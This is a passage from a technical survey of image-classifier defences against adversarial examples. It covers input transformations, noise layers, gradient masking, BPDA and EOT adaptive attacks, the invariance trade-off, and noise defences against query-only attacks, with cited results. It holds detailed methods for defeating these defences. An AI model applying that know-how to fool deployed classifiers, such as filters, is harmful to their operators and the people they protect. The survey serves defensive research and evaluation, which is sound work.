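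The size of the perturbation also affects how well JPEG compression works. At FGSM limits of 5/255 and 10/255, the same compression barely raised the probability of the original label. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a classifier given JPEG-compressed images correctly labels 70.30% of clean images, and its accuracy under black-box PGD falls from 65.68% to 49.48% as the attack gets stronger.

Some recent work suggests that both mechanisms operate together. Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, studied perturbations that stop an image generator from learning a new object. They found that JPEG compression weakened the high-frequency part and also made the sizes of the remaining changes look more like those in clean images. JPEG alone did not let the generator learn the object, but it made other defences work better. *Compression as an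 Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) argues that compression can also amplify attacks by changing the shape of the classifier's decision regions.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Clean accuracy limits what a defence can achieve, and how fast it falls depends on the kind of perturbation as well as its size. The table gives Dziedzic and Krishnan's clean accuracies for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with approximate L2 distortions calculated by assuming evenly spread pixel values and no clipping.

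| Defence | Setting | Defence distortion | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0 | 93.56% |
| Colour depth | 6 bits | 0.25 | 93.3% |
| Colour depth | 4 bits | 1.1 | 91.9% |
| Colour depth | 2 bits | 5.3 | 87.4% |
| Uniform noise | bound 0.03 | 1.0 | 92.59% |
| Uniform noise | bound 0.07 | 2.2 | 85.2% |
| Uniform noise | bound 0.1 | 3.2 | 70.67% |

At a distortion of about 1, rounding and noise reduce accuracy by nearly the same amount. At larger distortions, noise is far more harmful. 2-bit colour distorts the image more than the strongest noise in the table, but reduces accuracy by only 6 points, compared with 23 for the noise. Rounding never makes a darker pixel brighter than a lighter one, so outlines mostly survive, while noise changes neighbouring pixels independently. The kind of perturbation therefore affects the upper edge of the recovery window, even if it has little effect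 on the lower edge.

Frequency compression behaves differently again. Discarding half of the frequency information cost about 2 points, but discarding three-quarters cost 14.

The same trade-off appears with more elaborate transformations. In *Stochastic Security*, Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020) repeatedly adjusted each CIFAR-10 image to look more typical to a generative model, adding a little noise at every step. Ten steps left clean accuracy at about 96% but restored almost none of the images attacked with non-adaptive PGD. With 1,500 steps, robust accuracy reached 78.9%, while clean accuracy fell to 84.1%.

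### Training on perturbed images

A defender can reduce this loss of accuracy by training the classifier on perturbed images. Yin and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation varied randomly between 0 and 0.1. Its accuracy on clean images fell from 96.3% to 93.7%, but its accuracy on images with shot noise, the grain of photographs taken in dim light, rose from 68% to 92%. Accuracy also rose on some perturbations that the network had not seen in training, such as JPEG compression, where it went from 80% to 91%.

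However, accuracy on low-contrast images fell from 82% to 57%, and on foggy images from 90% to 72%. Yin and colleagues attribute this to a shift towards low-frequency information, which fog and contrast changes distort. Matching a perturbation's size and frequencies was not enough to prepare the network for it. When the researchers trained on random noise with the same frequency spectrum as fog, accuracy on the foggiest images dropped from 74% to 46%.

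Dziedzic and Krishnan found that a network needs to be trained with noise once the noise is about as large as the standard deviation of the values it perturbs. Below that level, an operator can defend an existing classifier without retraining it. Sharad and colleagues similarly found that moderate noise didn't require retraining, although earlier work had suggested that input transformations were effective only if the network was also trained on transformed inputs.

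Training a network to tolerate noise does not necessarily move its boundary much farther away. Sutton and colleagues added noise to CIFAR-10 images during training but not at test time. Even large noise barely reduced the share of images open to attack, and it greatly reduced accuracy. The flat-boundary formula may explain why the gain was small. If training cuts the error rate at σ = 0.1 a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, the distance to the nearest error grows only from 0.23 to 0.37, so an attacker needs only 60% more distortion.

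The noise that Yin and colleagues used reduced clean accuracy by less than 3 points, so noise does not always cause a loss as large as the one Sutton and colleagues saw. The size of the loss probably depends on the noise level, the network and the training method.

### Noise in the inner layers

RobustNet adds fresh noise before every convolutional layer, during both training and use. Dziedzic and Krishnan tested it with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, using a standard deviation of 0.2 at the input and 0.1 in the inner layers. This version resisted C&W better than versions with noise only in the inner layers or only at the input, even when the input noise was raised to 0.3. Without training on noise, the input noise alone would probably have ruined the classifier's accuracy, since it was more than three times as strong as the strongest uniform noise in the table above.

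Adding noise to the network's weights worked less well. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 did not improve robustness, and at 0.02 it reduced a network trained without noise to guessing. Training with noise allowed Dziedzic and Krishnan to raise the standard deviation to 0.07, which improved robustness but lowered clean accuracy. They attribute the difference to a network having far fewer weights than values passing through its layers, and to those values varying about ten times as much, so they can absorb more noise.

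RobustNet's success seems to contradict Sutton and colleagues' result, but the two experiments differ in more than where they add noise. RobustNet is still random at test time, both when the attacker searches for an adversarial example and when the classifier labels it. Some of its apparent robustness comes from misleading gradients. When the attacker averaged over repeated noise draws, accuracy was about 10% lower than under standard PGD. Sutton and colleagues' networks were deterministic at test time, so they had no such protection. Sutton and colleagues also counted how many images were vulnerable, while Dziedzic and Krishnan measured accuracy at different attack distortions, which can reveal a modest increase in the distortion an attacker needs.

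In Dziedzic and Krishnan's tests, RobustNet, which uses noise layers, did better against C&W, while adversarial training did better against PGD, the attack used in that training. Combining the two defended better against both attacks than adversarial training alone, even when the attacker took the noise into account.

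## Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attacker treats the defence C and the classifier f as one model, f(C(x)), and looks for a small change to x that makes it fail. This takes almost no extra work against frequency compression, because cutting off the high frequencies is a linear operation with a simple gradient. Following that gradient puts the whole perturbation into the low frequencies, which the filter passes unchanged. In Dziedzic and Krishnan's tests with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, discarding half of the frequency information gave up to 50% robust accuracy against a non-adaptive C&W attack with an L2 distortion of 0.4. Robust accuracy fell to 0% when the attack included the defence's gradient.

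Many other defences have no gradient that an attacker can simply follow. This can make a defence look robust even though adversarial examples still exist, an effect called gradient masking.

### How a defence masks the gradient

By the chain rule, the gradient that PGD needs is

∇ₓ L(f(C(x))) = J_C(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z)), evaluated at z = C(x)

where L is the loss and J_C is the matrix of derivatives showing how each output pixel of the defence responds to a small change in each input pixel. For a rounding step, J_C is zero almost everywhere. With 2-bit colour, a pixel value of 0.47 rounds to 1/3, and so does 0.48. The whole product is therefore zero, and PGD leaves the image where it started. But raising the pixel to 0.51 would change the rounded value to 2/3, so an attacker can still alter what the classifier receives.

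A random transformation has a gradient, but the gradient changes with each draw. If the defence shifts the image by a random number of pixels, the gradient from one draw shows how to fool the classifier only at that position. The next draw uses a different position, so successive steps of the attack partly cancel.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call these two effects shattered and stochastic gradients. They also describe a third effect, vanishing and exploding gradients, which occurs when a defence passes the image through a network many times in sequence. They examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on one of these effects. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

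"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" lists five signs that an attack is failing for lack of a good gradient. One-step attacks may outperform iterative ones, and attackers without access to the model's gradients may outperform those with it. Random sampling may find adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed. The attack's success rate may not rise with the distortion limit, or may stay below 100% even with no limit.

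Thermometer encoding, one of the seven, showed such a sign. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Combined with adversarial training, it seemed to give 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against an attacker with full access, but adversarial examples made for a different network reduced accuracy to 67%. When Athalye and colleagues gave the attack a usable gradient, accuracy fell to 30%, below the 47% they measured for adversarial training without the encoding. The designers had trained the network on examples from the weaker attack, so it had not learned to resist the stronger one.

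### Approximating the blocked step

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is the remedy for a blocked gradient. The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, when computing the model's output, but substitutes a smooth function on the backward pass, when computing the gradient. Most defences return an image close to their input, so the simplest substitute is the identity function, whose derivative is 1:

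∇ₓ L(f(C(x))) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z)), evaluated at z = C(x)

Suppose the loss would rise if the pixel in the rounding example were brighter. BPDA raises the pixel's value from 0.47 in steps of 0.01, even though the first few steps don't change the rounded image. Once the pixel passes 0.5, its rounded value jumps to 2/3, and the next forward pass uses the new value. Many steps are slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps. The real defence has to stay in the forward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both directions, the attack was far less effective or failed completely.

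They used BPDA on four of the five defences in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (2018). These were colour-depth reduction, JPEG, a method that deletes random pixels and fills them in smoothly, and "quilting", which rebuilds the image from patches of clean ones. Because the last two are also random, the attack on them averaged the gradient over many draws as well. The fifth defence, cropping and rescaling, needed only the averaging. The strongest of the five had kept over 60% accuracy on ImageNet at a distortion of 1% of the image's own length. Athalye and colleagues reduced the strongest to 0% and obtained the wrong label they had chosen for every image. (Their text gives a root-mean-square change of 0.05 per colour value and their results table 0.005. The smaller figure fits a 1% distortion better, since typical pixel values are around a half.)

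A more elaborate substitute for a transformation can give an attacker less useful gradients than the identity does. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) re-examined BaRT, the random mixture of image transformations, in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*. BaRT's designers had tested it with BPDA, using small trained networks to imitate each transformation. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, this attack left BaRT with 52% robust accuracy, while substituting the identity left it with 36%. Using exact gradients where they existed, and the trained networks only for the other transformations, left it with 25%. One fault in the networks was that each output pixel depended only on input pixels up to 11 positions away, so they could not imitate a crop that moves parts of the image much farther.

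Some defences are trained networks, so attackers can compute their gradients exactly. In *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021) put learned denoisers in front of adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. Under adaptive attack, the denoisers could make the system less robust than the classifier alone, because the attacker can fool the denoiser too. In one test, the average L1 distance from the natural images was 7.5 for the attacked images and 18.7 after denoising. The denoisers had been trained only on attacks against the classifier. Training them on attacks against the whole system helped but did not fully solve the problem.

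### Averaging over random draws

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is the remedy for a random gradient. The attacker aims at the average loss over all the defence's possible draws. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from n independent draws:

ḡ = (g₁ + … + g_n) / n

Here g_i is the gradient under draw i. Let g be the true average and s² the expected squared distance of a single draw from it. Then

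E‖ḡ − g‖² = (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ E[(g_i − g)·(g_j − g)] = (1/n²) · n · s² = s²/n

The terms with i ≠ j vanish because the draws are independent and each deviation has mean zero. Averaging n draws therefore divides the variance by n and the typical error by √n.

Suppose the gradient at one pixel is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1. PGD with an L∞ limit uses only the gradient's sign, and a single draw gives the right sign 54% of the time. Averaging 10 draws raises this to 62%, and averaging 100 raises it to 84%.

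The number of draws an attacker needs does not depend on how many transformations the defence can choose from. The version of random resizing and padding that Athalye and colleagues attacked has about 12,500 combinations of size and position. Its designers' strongest attack used a small fixed set of these combinations and left 32.8% accuracy. They wrote that attacking a much larger set would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues instead sampled from the full distribution and reduced accuracy to 0%, counting an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong on all ten draws.

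Often the attacker does not need to average over random draws at each step, as EOT does. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, repeated earlier attacks without EOT. Random resizing failed on every image after 200 steps with one draw each, whereas the original attack had used 30,000 gradient computations. A defence that rotated ImageNet pictures by up to 90 degrees in either direction also failed on every image, whether the attack took 50 steps with one draw each or 10 steps with five draws each.

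Taking many small steps has much the same effect as averaging over many draws. In the example above, if an attacker took 100 steps of equal size, each based on a single draw, about eight more would go in the right direction than in the wrong one. The pixel would end up changed in the right direction about 76% of the time, compared with 84% for one step based on 100 draws.

EOT becomes worthwhile when the randomness is strong. Against Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, Gao and colleagues' targeted attack succeeded 40.3% of the time with 100 steps of ten draws each, and 34.8% of the time with 1,000 steps of one draw each.

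### Random image transformations under adaptive attack

Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, tested randomised transformations on Deeplab v2, a network that assigns a class to every pixel of an image. They measured robustness as the network's overlap with the true regions under attack, divided by its overlap on unattacked images. Random JPEG compression, blurring, colour jitter and conversion to grey all made this ratio much higher when the attack did not account for them. When the attack used EOT over ten random draws of the transformation, colour jitter and grey conversion gave no benefit, and JPEG and blurring gave only a marginal one.

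Changing the image's size gave a similar result. An attack designed at full size left 96.9% of the normal overlap when the network processed the image at half size. An attack designed at three sizes together left 20.0% at half size and 16.8% at full size, almost as little as attacks designed for each size alone. One perturbation can therefore work against several versions of an image with little loss of effectiveness.

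EOT with ten draws lowered RobustNet's accuracy by only about 10 points, and Dziedzic and Krishnan gained little from using more draws. Diminishing returns are normal here, because averaging ten draws already removes 90% of the gradient's variance. The remaining accuracy could reflect real robustness or an attack that was still too weak.

Sitawarin and colleagues show how weak a standard EOT attack can be. They built a random-transformation defence from a pool of 33 differentiable transformations and tuned its settings automatically for robustness. The table gives the defence's accuracy against three attacks. AutoAttack is a standard set of four attacks designed for non-random classifiers, combined here with EOT.

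| Attack | CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | Imagenette, limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1% | 89.0% |
| AutoAttack with EOT | 61.1% | 85.5% |
| PGD with EOT | 33.8% | 70.8% |
| Sitawarin and colleagues' attack | 29.9% | 6.3% |

Their attack averages the logits over the draws before computing the loss, and maximises the margin by which the highest-scoring wrong class leads the correct one. This gives a less variable gradient than averaging the usual loss draw by draw. The attack also reduces the influence of some of the network's layers on the gradient, and combines several momentum terms, which carry over information from earlier steps. On Imagenette, accuracy was 51% under the first two changes without momentum, and 23% under the momentum method alone. The full attack needed over a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off.

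The defence had appeared robust on Imagenette almost entirely because the earlier attack was weak. On CIFAR-10, PGD with EOT was already close to the best attack result, and the defence retained 29.9% accuracy. It therefore provided some robustness, but less than an adversarially trained network without random transformations, which retained 45.3%. The results on the two datasets are not directly comparable because the distortion limit was twice as high on Imagenette. A stronger attack could also lower the CIFAR-10 figure.

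Adaptive tests by Guesmi and Shafique (2025) and Gu et al. (2026) agree with the 2018 and 2022 results on simple transformations, although the newer tests cover only a few models and datasets.

Keeping the transformation secret is not a dependable alternative. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that common preprocessing choices are few, so attackers can often approximate the one in use. The paper proposes scrambling the input with a secret key, using a method based on the AES encryption standard. This defence assumes that the attacker does not have the key. An EOT attacker can sample a known distribution of transformations, but cannot reproduce an encryption step without its key.

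### The invariance trade-off

Strong random transformations reduce clean accuracy, so defenders usually train the classifier on transformed images. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection. They call a classifier invariant to the transformations t if

f(t(x)) = f(x) for every draw of t and every input x

A perfectly invariant classifier gives the same label with the defence as without it, so any adversarial example for the undefended classifier still works.

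They prove a more gradual version in a model with one-dimensional inputs. Classes +1 and −1 follow normal distributions with means +1 and −1 and standard deviation 1, and the classifier returns the sign of x. The attacker can shift x by up to ε. The defence adds Gaussian noise with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, which moves inputs right by 1 on average and scatters them. Retraining moves the boundary right by 1 to compensate, and a majority vote over many draws cancels the scatter.

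The table gives the results for ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, calculated from their formulas. The last column is Gao and colleagues' measure of robustness, which counts only inputs that the defended classifier gets right before the attack.

| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of initially correct inputs that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, no retraining | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
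| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

By Gao and colleagues' measure, the defence helps most before retraining, and its benefit disappears as invariance rises. Robust accuracy over all inputs instead rises with invariance, but never exceeds that of the undefended classifier. Gao and colleagues attribute the apparent robustness to errors that the defence introduces. The noise makes the classifier wrong on many inputs near the decision boundary, and their measure excludes these inputs, leaving ones that are harder to attack.

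Their experiments on Imagenette show the same trade-off. They applied up to six BaRT transformations to a ResNet-34 classifier's inputs, before and after training it on transformed images. Training raised clean accuracy above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 or more, targeted attacks almost never succeeded before training but succeeded much more often afterwards. A classifier confused by noise may often be wrong but rarely return the attacker's chosen label, so the low success rate before training does not necessarily mean the noise protected it.

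The argument does not cover every random defence, because the theorem requires a specific kind of boundary. In one dimension the boundary is a single point and cannot curve, so a majority vote restores exactly the undefended classifier. In the curved-boundary example from CIFAR-10, voting changes the classifier. Without noise, an attacker needs a distortion of just over 0.2 to change the label of an image 0.2 from the boundary. Noise with σ = 0.05 shifts the effective boundary by 0.19, so even an attacker with perfect gradients needs about 0.39 to get the wrong label in half the draws. The noise hardly ever changes the label of the original image, so the defence loses almost no clean accuracy.

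The definition of invariance is also stricter than a defender needs, because it covers every possible input, while clean accuracy depends only on natural ones. A defence can change the labels of attacked images without affecting those of natural images. Gao and colleagues name this as one way to avoid the trade-off. But an adaptive attacker looks for points where the wrong label is also stable, so the defence helps only to the extent that such points lie farther from the original image. The usual tests can miss a modest gain of this kind. An L∞ limit of 0.031 on a 299 by 299 colour image allows an L2 distortion of about 16, so a defence that raised the L2 distortion an attack needs from 0.2 to 0.39 would still score 0%.

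Dziedzic and Krishnan reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that perturbation defences resist adaptive attacks only if the network has trained with the perturbation. Gao and colleagues, however, kept the noise level the same and compared a classifier trained with the noise to one trained without it, leaving out images that were already misclassified. In Dziedzic and Krishnan's study, training helped mainly by letting the network work under much stronger noise. Training can therefore make a given amount of noise less effective as a defence but allow the defender to add more.

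Robustness also depends on which attacks the classifier is trained against. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks*, averaged a classifier's outputs over eight or nine fixed crops of each image. Adversarial training against attacks that had to work on all the crops together raised robust accuracy under PGD from 49.7% to 54.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 93.2% to 95.7% on MNIST. Training against attacks on each crop separately gave 93.4% on MNIST, barely better than ordinary adversarial training. The crops were not random, but the result shows that invariance and robustness can increase together if training includes attacks on the whole system.

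The trade-off therefore accounts well for defences that add randomness and then train the classifier to ignore it, with no other reason for the classifier to choose the correct label. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) similarly concludes that randomness rarely helps a defence that makes no principled use of it. Randomised smoothing does make principled use of randomness, because it uses the distribution of labels over many noisy copies of an input to prove that small changes cannot alter the answer. Gao and colleagues exempt that use of noise from their criticism.

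### Repeated attempts

A random defence also gives the attacker a fresh chance with each submission. If an adversarial example gets past the defence with probability p on one draw, the chance of at least one success in k independent tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.2, the defence returns the right label four times out of five. But an attacker has a 49% chance of at least one success in three tries, and a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% chance in ten. Athalye and colleagues counted an attack on random resizing as successful only if it produced ten wrong answers out of ten. Under that rule, the attack in this example would have a success rate of about one in ten million. The strict rule made their results more convincing, but it would greatly understate the risk to a system where one wrong answer is enough, such as a filter that lets an attacker try again after each rejection.

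The calculation applies to a single image, and average robust accuracy does not determine p. If a defence with 80% robust accuracy fails on each attacked image in a fifth of draws, ten tries would reduce its accuracy to 11%. If it always fails on the same fifth of images and never on the rest, repeated tries would gain the attacker nothing. Evaluations need to report how often the defence fails on each image, as well as the average.

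The rule for counting successful attacks can also change published figures. Sitawarin and colleagues found 85.5% accuracy on Imagenette after AutoAttack when they tested the finished adversarial examples on fresh draws. Accuracy fell to 77.3% when they counted an image as lost if the defence misclassified it even once during the attack. They note that an attacker who needs only one success would do better with an attack other than EOT, since EOT optimises the average result rather than the chance of at least one success.

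Hill and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge a random defence by its output averaged over enough draws to be stable, and that the 10 to 30 samples typical of EOT attacks may be too few. This test is right for an operator who averages that many draws before answering, but one who uses a single draw per submission is still exposed to repeated attempts. Fixing the draw for each image would stop an attacker from gaining anything by resubmitting an identical file, but changing one pixel by a single level would make it a new image and could produce a new draw.

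## Noise against attacks that only query the model

An attacker who can only submit images to an online classifier and see its outputs cannot compute its gradients directly. Whether the service returns a score for every class or only the top label, the attacker can learn how to change an image by submitting slightly different versions and comparing the outputs. The service can make these comparisons unreliable by adding fresh noise to every submitted image.

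### Estimating a slope from two answers

Let f(x) be the true class's score minus the highest score of any other class, so the attack succeeds once f falls below zero. The attacker draws a random direction u, whose D entries are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and moves the image along it by a probe size m. Two answers then give the slope of f along u:

s = (f(x + m·u) − f(x)) / m ≈ ∇f·u

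Multiplying s by u gives a crude estimate of the gradient, which is right on average and improves as the attacker averages over more directions. NES, one of the standard attacks, works this way. Search-based attacks such as Square try a change and keep it if f falls, without estimating a gradient.

Now suppose the defence adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation v to each image it receives. The two queries get independent noise vectors, v·e₁ and v·e₂, and the slope becomes

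s′ = (f(x + m·u + v·e₁) − f(x + v·e₂)) / m ≈ ∇f·u + (v/m) ∇f·(e₁ − e₂)

The first term is the true slope, which has variance ‖∇f‖² over random directions. The second is the error. Each entry of e₁ − e₂ has variance 2, so

error variance / signal variance = 2(v/m)²

The error has twice the signal's variance at v = m and 200 times the signal's variance at v = 10m. Repeating both queries n times and averaging divides the error's variance by n, so at v = 10m it takes about 200 repeats, or 400 queries, to make the two variances equal. Even then, the estimated slope has the wrong sign a quarter of the time.

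A search-based attack depends only on the sign. In the same linear model, the noise reverses the sign with probability arctan(√2·v/m)/π. This is 30% at v = m and 48% at v = 10m, where the attacker is choosing almost at random.

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, identified v/m as the quantity that matters. They proved an upper bound on the queries a gradient-estimating attack needs, and the bound grows about 229-fold as v rises from zero to 10m. In the linear calculation, the variance of the whole gradient estimate grows by a similar factor, about 201. However, an upper bound only limits how many queries the attack could need, so only experiments can show that noise stops real attacks.

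### Noise too small to change labels

Suppose an image lies 0.2 from a flat boundary, and f falls steadily from 1 to 0 on the way there, a slope of 5. Noise with v = 0.01 typically changes f by 0.05 and would need a draw 20 standard deviations from the mean to change the label, so the label is safe. But a probe of size 0.001 typically changes f by only 0.005, while the noise in the two queries changes the measured difference by about 0.07, so the difference is useless to the attacker.

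Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise*, measured a similar effect on a real network. At v = 0.01, f varied with a standard deviation of about 0.04 on clean CIFAR-10 images, and only 2.1% of the labels changed.

Noise this weak does little to a finished adversarial example. In the earlier curved-boundary case, it left the wrong label in place 89% of the time at a depth of 0.02. A defence against query attacks can still succeed, because it only has to stop the attacker from finding an adversarial example.

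A defence that leaves the images unchanged separates the two mechanisms more cleanly. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, alter the returned scores so that the slope an attacker infers from them points away from the true one. The change is deterministic and never affects which class scores highest, so every adversarial example that fools the undefended classifier also fools the defended one. With a limit of 1,000 queries, the defence cut the Square attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 99.38% to 30.71%, and that entire drop must come from obstructing the search.

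### Success rates within a query budget

Byun and colleagues ran six attacks on ResNet-50 with 250 ImageNet pictures, an L2 limit of 5 and up to 20,000 queries per picture. The average success rate was 87.9% without a defence, 29.5% with noise at v = 0.001 and 10.0% at v = 0.01. The stronger noise reduced clean accuracy by only 0.66 points.

Very weak noise often delayed an attack rather than stopping it. At v = 0.001, SimBA, which adds or subtracts one simple pattern at a time, succeeded on 27.2% of pictures after 5,000 queries and 50.4% after 20,000. At v = 0.01, the same increase in queries raised its success rate only from 8.4% to 10.0%.

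Qin and colleagues gave the attackers more freedom, letting them choose the probe size and average each answer over 1, 5 or 10 repeats, whichever worked best. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10 within 10,000 queries, calculated from the reported failure rates. SimBA had an L2 limit of 1, and the other attacks had an L∞ limit of 0.05. In the last column, the network was also fine-tuned on noisy images to tolerate stronger noise.

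| Attack | No defence | Noise, v = 0.02 | Fine-tuned, v = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 99% | 95% | 48% |
| ZO-signSGD | 94% | 86% | 27% |
| Bandit | 97% | 52% | 16% |
| SignHunter | 97% | 77% | 59% |
| Square | 98% | 88% | 62% |
| SimBA | 96% | 45% | 14% |
| ECO | 100% | 31% | 13% |
| Clean accuracy | 96.6% | 93.6% | 92.4% |

Noise that lowered clean accuracy by three points barely affected NES, raising the average number of queries per successful attack only from 466 to 843. Stronger noise on the fine-tuned network was a better defence, but not all of the improvement came from corrupting the search, because fine-tuning alone, with no noise at test time, cut NES's success rate to 59%. Against Bandit, fine-tuning alone left the success rate at 88%, so most of the improvement there came from the noise.

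Javeri and colleagues included input noise with v = 0.01 among the defences they compared with their own. They tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 1,000 queries.

| Attack | No defence | Input noise | Gradient confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit, L2 | 82.7% | 11.6% | 0.9% |
| Bandit, L∞ | 98.0% | 41.5% | 28.1% |
| Square, L2 | 87.8% | 24.9% | 4.2% |
| Square, L∞ | 99.4% | 80.5% | 30.7% |
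| SignHunter, L∞ | 99.0% | 66.5% | 14.5% |
| BruSLe, few pixels | 79.8% | 82.9% | 38.6% |

The ratio of noise to probe size probably explains much of the variation in the middle column. The L∞ version of Square changes whole blocks of pixels by its full limit of 0.05, five times the noise's standard deviation. BruSLe replaces a few pixels with values from another image, so its probes change those pixels even more, and the noise gave no protection against it.

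### Attacks that see only labels

When a service returns only labels, a small change to an image gives the attacker no information unless the image is close to the decision boundary. Attackers therefore work along the boundary, where even weak noise can change the label. In four such attacks on CIFAR-10, Byun and colleagues found that the noise changed the label on 13% to 39% of the attackers' queries, compared with 0.2% of clean images at v = 0.001 and 2.1% at v = 0.01.

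The Boundary attack is the oldest of the four. It starts from a heavily distorted image that the model misclassifies, moves it towards the original until it is near the decision boundary, then takes random steps along the boundary to reduce the distortion. Dziedzic and Krishnan tried it on RobustNet and found that only about 20% of the starting images were still adversarial when the main part of the attack began. The model had misclassified the others under one draw of its noise and then classified them correctly under the next.

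They then repeated the starting step until every image in the batch was adversarial, and ran the attack for 25,000 iterations. It still failed to evade RobustNet, because the boundary it follows changed with every query. This result doesn't show the effect of input noise alone, since RobustNet also adds noise in every inner layer and was trained with noise. They say that testing each direction several times would have helped, but that an attack that already needed many queries would then have needed several times more.

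A defence can also easily beat the Boundary attack without making the model robust. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018) chose it as one of three fixed attacks for the warm-up to a contest, and they expected many "uninteresting defenses" to pass the warm-up without generalising to other attacks.

Later label-only attacks are less affected by noise. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) estimates the boundary's direction from a batch of probes instead of taking one random step at a time. With enough queries, it matched or beat strong white-box attacks on Cao and Gong's region voting. This defence is comparatively easy for the attacker because it votes over many noisy copies, which makes the returned label more stable.

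In Byun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, a single draw of noise per query cut HopSkipJump's success rate after 10,000 queries from 89.2% to 81.9% with v = 0.001 and to 22.7% with v = 0.01. *PopSkipJump* (2021) redesigned the attack for models with random answers, on the grounds that existing label-only attacks usually fail when answers are even slightly noisy. The new attack reportedly performs as well on randomised defences as the best label-only attacks do on undefended networks. Byun and colleagues' low success rates therefore apply to attacks that assume a deterministic model, and may be a poor guide to how attacks designed for a noisy model would perform.

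### Larger probes

The attacker's most query-efficient response to the noise is a larger probe. Making the probe size m ten times larger cuts the error's relative variance a hundredfold without extra queries, whereas averaging ten repeats cuts it only tenfold and takes ten times as many queries.

Qin and colleagues tested larger probes and found that the NES attack almost never failed on CIFAR-10 when the noise size and probe size were both 0.01. They concluded that earlier work had overestimated how well small noise defends a model because it hadn't considered larger probes. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2023) also found that larger attack steps weakened every defence it tested, including input noise. Byun and colleagues discussed larger probes but didn't test them, so their average attack success rate of 10.0% probably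 understates how often an attacker who knows about the noise would succeed.

An attacker can't enlarge the probe indefinitely, because f is not linear. To second order, the measured slope includes an error of ½m·uᵀHu, where H is the Hessian of f, and this error grows with m. When Qin and colleagues raised m from 0.01 to 0.05 on ImageNet, NES's failure rate rose from 5.1% to 22.8% and Bandit's from 5.0% to 25.7%. A defender therefore needs noise larger than the largest probe that still works, so Qin and colleagues fine-tuned the network to tolerate noise of v = 0.05.

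### Averaging over repeated queries

Qin and colleagues also tested averaging, the query-only form of EOT, with v = 0.02 and m = 0.001. With these values, the error has 800 times the signal's variance, and averaging ten repeats reduces this only to 80 times. When they allowed ten times as many queries to cover the repeats, NES's failure rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 48.4% to 34.2%. With the total fixed at 10,000 queries, ten repeats lowered it only to 44.3%, and raised the ImageNet failure rate from 76.2% to 78.1%. The same ten repeats helped Square much more, lowering its CIFAR-10 failure rate from 30.1% to 12.1%.

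NES probably succeeded on half the images, despite such a noisy estimate, because the distortion limit was generous. An L∞ limit of 0.05 allows an L2 distortion of about 2.8 on CIFAR-10. If the boundary is flat and 0.2 away in L2 distance, an attack direction needs a cosine of only 0.07 with the best direction to reach it. The variance ratio shows how much noise damages each estimate, but it doesn't directly give the number of queries an attack needs.

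Both 2021 papers argue that averaging repeated queries helps the attacker only up to a point, but neither argument is convincing. Qin and colleagues point to a term in their upper bound that does not shrink as repeats increase, but this term looks like a product of the proof. With unlimited repeats, the attacker would see the exact average of f over the noise. That average cannot change faster than f's own maximum rate, so the usual limit on the variance of an undefended estimate would apply again, however large v/m is.

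Byun and colleagues object that the average of f over the noise differs from f itself. Their example is the squared length of x, whose average exceeds the true value by Dv². This excess is the same at every x, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one output from another. More generally, the attacker wants to fool the noisy model, so that model's average output is the right target.

Their experiment shows that averaging can help an attack but takes many more queries. They tested HopSkipJump on CIFAR-10 with v = 0.01, using a majority vote over repeated queries. Within 10,000 queries, five votes per image lowered its success rate from 22.7% to 18.2%, because the attack could take fewer steps. With 200,000 queries, the success rate was 46.6% with twenty votes per image, compared with 31.0% without voting. Two other label-only attacks, Sign-OPT and GeoDA, did not improve with ten votes and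 ten times the queries. Javeri and colleagues tested averaging against their own defence and two others that alter the scores, but not against input noise.

### Adversarial examples from another model

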